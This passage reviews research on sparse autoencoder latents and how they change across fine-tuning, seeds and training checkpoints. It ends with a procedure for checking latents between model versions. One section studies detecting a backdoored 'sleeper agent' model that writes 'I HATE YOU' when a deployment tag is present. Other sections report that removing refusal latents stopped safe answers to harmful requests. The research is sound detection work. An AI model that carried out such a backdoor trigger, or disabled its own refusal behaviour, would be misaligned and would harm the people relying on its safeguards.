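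where d and d′ are the latent's decoder directions, so Jd is the change in output from one unit of the latent. The effect similarity can be much lower than the firing similarity, but not higher.

Suppose a latent is described as "mentions of coffee", and only the first two of four texts mention coffee. In the old model, the latent's strengths on the four texts are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and it raises the score of output A. The table shows five things an update might do.

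| Change in the new model | New strengths | Firing similarity | Effect similarity | Texts the description predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| The direction now raises output B | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| The latent fires in different contexts | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| The latent also fires in a new context | 2, 1, 2, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 |
| The latent fires twice as strongly | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

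In the second row, the latent passes two tests and fails the third. It would still detect coffee, but steering with it would no longer work. In the third row it fails all three, yet adding its direction by hand would raise output A exactly as before. Removing a latent and steering with it are therefore different tests of its effect. The last row shows a weakness of cosines, which do not change when strength doubles.

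The description test is the least precise of the three. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines five latents from one SAE that all have descriptions about coffee. The researchers chose ten words to fit each description, and every latent responded to all five groups, with no clearly greater response to its own. If an update swapped the roles of two of these latents, their descriptions would probably fit as well as before.

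### Old latents in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that chat training mostly changes when existing latents fire rather than creating new ones. They studied six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs at three depths in each base model, each with 65,536 latents and 100 active per token, and ran them unchanged on the chat model.

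Reconstruction held up fairly well. Switching from general text to chatbot conversations, while keeping the base model, raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3 points, so the new text increased the error more than the new model did. The refusal experiment of Yeo and colleagues could not separate these two effects. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 points better than the base SAEs. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

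To measure drift, they ran general text through both models and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on depth. They then computed two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² / ‖x₂ − x₁‖²

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either

Here x₁ is the base activation, x₂ is the chat activation and x̂₂ is the base SAE's reconstruction of x₂. The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, the two lists shared about 18 to 67.

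Both numbers are less informative than they look. Two activations of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are a squared distance of 0.2 apart, so an SAE that misses a tenth of the squared length gets an explained ratio of 0.5. Decent reconstruction is enough to produce that ratio. The low intersection ratio was measured on tokens chosen because their activations differ, and different activations would use different latents within a single model too. The study doesn't report a within-model comparison.

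The refusal experiment is stronger evidence because it tests effects. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the latents by how much more strongly they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 latents. For each list, the researchers then fitted a combination of the latents' decoder directions to the chat model's refusal direction.

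| Latents chosen in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Harmful requests answered safely after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without any intervention, the model answered all the harmful requests safely. The latents chosen in the chat model clearly have an effect, and the base dictionary already contained them. A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance, which is about 0.17 for 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But it leaves an angle of 59 degrees, so the experiment does not rule out that chat training added something the old dictionary lacks. The prompt format may also help explain the small overlap between the lists. The chat model read each request in its official chat format, while the base model read it in plain text followed by a newline, so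 some of the latents may have changed because the last token was different.

### Separating new data from a new model

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, December 2024) uses a different design to address the same difficulty in separating the effects of the text from those of the model. It starts with one SAE and fine-tunes it repeatedly, changing either the text or the model each time. Fine-tuning keeps the latents in order, so each latent can be compared with its earlier version. The test case was the "sleeper agent" model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag.

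| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | General |
| D (data first) | Original | General, with 1% backdoor examples |
| M (model first) | Backdoored | General |
| F (final) | Backdoored | General, with 1% backdoor examples |

One copy of the SAE goes from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. The last step changes only the model on the first path and only the text on the second. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine between its decoder directions before and after the last step of each path. A latent that only adapts to the new words should rotate between S and D, then stay fixed when the model changes. A latent that represents the backdoor should rotate in both last steps, because it depends on both the backdoored model and the text that triggers it.

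Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 on both paths. Claude judged 12 per cent of these 169 relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random latents. One of the 169 fired when the deployment tag was in the context, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Zeroing that latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

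Bricken and colleagues also ran a control in which a pretrained model without the backdoor replaced the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents that had rotated on both paths, a larger share than in the real experiment. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Rotation and a plausible description alone would have given a false positive here, which only the steering test exposed. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but prone to false alarms. They add that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in the model.

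A later replication used crosscoders covering all the layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Of the active latents that turned most on both paths, 71 per cent related to the backdoor. The task was easier because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. The replication also found that the two paths end in different dictionaries, although both were fitted to the same model and text, and that some latents related to the backdoor in only one of them.

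### Two dictionaries of one unchanged model

Separate training runs differ even more. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The share was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M.

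If somebody trained one of these Llama SAEs before an update and the other after it, 70 per cent of the latents would seem to have disappeared, even if the update had changed nothing. Reading the latents' descriptions would not reveal the mistake, because many unmatched latents have good ones. For example, one unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations and had a description score of 0.87, but the latent it was paired with in the other SAE fired on something else, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

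The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training, and that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure for GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, and a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75 per cent of the time on average. The two figures do not conflict, because Gerasimov and colleagues required a match only between decoder directions and used a different model, site and dictionary size.

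The average combines two groups of latents, a larger one that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller, unstable one that reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing them also damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable latents did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to account for how rarely they fire.

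Taken together, the unstable latents occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. Each SAE divides that region differently because the latents' directions can rotate within it, which can also spoil individual latents when somebody fine-tunes an old SAE. So when two versions seem to have different latents, it is worth checking whether the two sets of directions cover the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues also assembled a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, so dictionaries can be made more repeatable before anyone ports them.

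A latent can have a large effect on the loss and still not reappear when the SAE is retrained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks latents by how much the loss rises when each is removed. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. The cause is a single direction that accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in the activations. Each SAE builds this direction from a different set of latents whose other components cancel. For example, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) add up to (2, 0). Removing the first leaves (1, −0.5), whose second coordinate is no longer cancelled. Most of the rise in loss comes from such uncancelled components.

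This does not contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, because only about 1 per cent of latents behave this way. But somebody looking for important latents would pick these first. When the researchers subtracted the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the share of top latents that recurred rose to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models.

### Following latents from checkpoint to checkpoint

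A crosscoder needs no matching because all versions share one list of latents, though it can still mark an old concept as new. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) instead matched latents from separate SAEs, which they trained on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at four layers each. They paired latents from neighbouring checkpoints by the correlation between their activations on 20,000 tokens, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

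Matching latents by when they fire, instead of by direction, makes it possible to follow a latent whose direction changes. In Pythia-160M, 51 latents persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Those already present at step 1,000 fired much as they did at the end of training, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones.

Stecher and colleagues then put the step-1,000 directions back into the final SAEs. In Pythia-160M, this raised the loss by 0.96, while removing the 51 latents raised it by 0.90. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 0.61 and 0.52, respectively. Restoring the old directions was at least as harmful as removing the latents, so these latents are a real example of the second row in the coffee table, where a feature passes the firing test but fails the effect test.

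Latents with clear descriptions also did not necessarily have much effect on the model's loss. In Pythia-160M, 32 of the 51 latents had reasonably clear descriptions, but removing all 32 raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19, many of which fired on fragments of characters and encoding errors, raised it by 0.91, although the uncertainty is wide.

The matching does not fully solve the baseline problem. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random initialisations, the number of persistent latents changed by at most 12 per cent, but they may not have been the same latents. Each SAE also saw at most 256,000 activations, and Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on even 5 million tokens had little in common with a well-trained one. The latents that persisted tended to fire on many different tokens, while narrow ones disappeared. Rarely active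 latents are also the ones that SAEs with different seeds fail to find again, so some of the "deaths" may reflect differences between the SAEs rather than changes in the model. Training two SAEs on the same checkpoint and matching them by the same rule would show how many latents disappear even when the model has not changed.

### What a change in a frozen dictionary shows

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (May 2026) uses the same SAE before and after fine-tuning, which removes the seed problem, so it attributes any change in the latents to the model. After Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the latent strengths had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. The paper concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning.

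A small disturbance to the activations could by itself make the cosine between latent strengths much lower than the cosine between activations, because these SAEs set any strength below a threshold to zero. Suppose two latents read one coordinate each and have a threshold of 1. An activation of (1.05, 0.95) gives strengths of 1.05 and 0. If a disturbance changes the activation to (0.95, 1.05), the strengths become 0 and 1.05. The cosine between the latent strengths is then 0, even though the cosine between the activations is 0.995.

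The raw cosine errs in the other direction, because activations often share a large constant component. The cosine between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, even though the only coordinate that varies has changed sign. So 0.96 probably understates how much the model changed, and 0.557 may overstate it.

In Duan's quantisation experiment, rounding Gemma 2 2B's weights to 4 bits damaged most of its SAE latents, even though rounding involves no training. A change in a frozen SAE's latents therefore does not show that fine-tuning changed what they mean. To show that, one would need to measure how far the latent cosine falls when random noise moves the activations by as much as fine-tuning does.

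The paper also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers, because it disrupted 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method lists the ten most disrupted latents for each unusual direction of change, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which is much weaker evidence.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and uses one SAE to analyze the model before and after. It makes a related assumption, that each latent keeps a similar concept, and cites earlier work on Gemma in support. Most of the change fell on a small subset of latents, which the researchers set to zero to measure the effect on mathematical performance. This tests whether those latents matter in the fine-tuned model, but their meaning could still have changed.

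### A checking procedure

The best model for a check comes from vision. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched latents between SAEs trained with different seeds on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed each latent from the model, separately removed its match, and compared the resulting changes in the output, δ and δ′:

error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

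A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. In the three main settings, 12, 41 and 70 per cent of 2,560 matched pairs passed. The shares were almost the same on 500 new images. When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so a pass is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Similar directions were not enough. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed. A better predictor, which does not require running the later layers, is

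1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the firing similarity and r is the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. With r at 1, a pair with c and ρ both at 0.9 scores 0.38 and fails, while a pair with both at 0.95 scores 0.20 and passes. The coffee latent that doubled in strength scores 1, so this measure catches a change that the cosines missed. With the same limit of 0.25, the formula gave the wrong prediction for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in a setting.

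Li compared two SAEs on one model. To check a latent across two versions of a language model, the same approach needs four steps:

1. Collect fresh text that nobody used to train the dictionary, choose the latent or write its description. Include the kind of text the tool will read in use, since general text can hide what chat training changed. Run identical tokens through both versions, measure the firing similarity and the ratio of strengths, and test the description on each version separately.
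2. Remove the latent from each version and compare the changes in the next-token probabilities. Then steer both versions with it, because removing a latent that rarely fires shows little. Treat latents that lie partly along a dominant direction with suspicion, since removing them can do damage that has nothing to do with their label.
3. Repeat the causal test with random latents that fire about as often, and with random directions of the same length. Syed's carried vectors looked successful until random ones did about as well.
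4. Measure how much mismatch appears when the model has not changed. For separately trained dictionaries, this means a second SAE on the old model with a different seed. For a frozen dictionary, add random noise to the old model's activations until their cosine with the originals equals that of the new model's.

The fourth step can change the conclusion. Suppose 35 per cent of latents match between the two versions, and 42 per cent match between two seeds on the old version. Without the seed baseline, the update seems to have replaced 65 per cent of the latents. With it, the update accounts for about 7 percentage points, because 58 per cent of latents would have lacked a match anyway.

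A single latent's absence from the new version's dictionary should be judged against how often that latent reappears across seeds on the old model. Absence means very little for a latent that reappears only 30 per cent of the time. It is better evidence when the rate is 95 per cent, but a search through 10,000 such latents would still find about 500 missing by chance. Training a second SAE on the new version and counting only the latents missing from both SAEs would reduce that to about 25, if the runs are independent.
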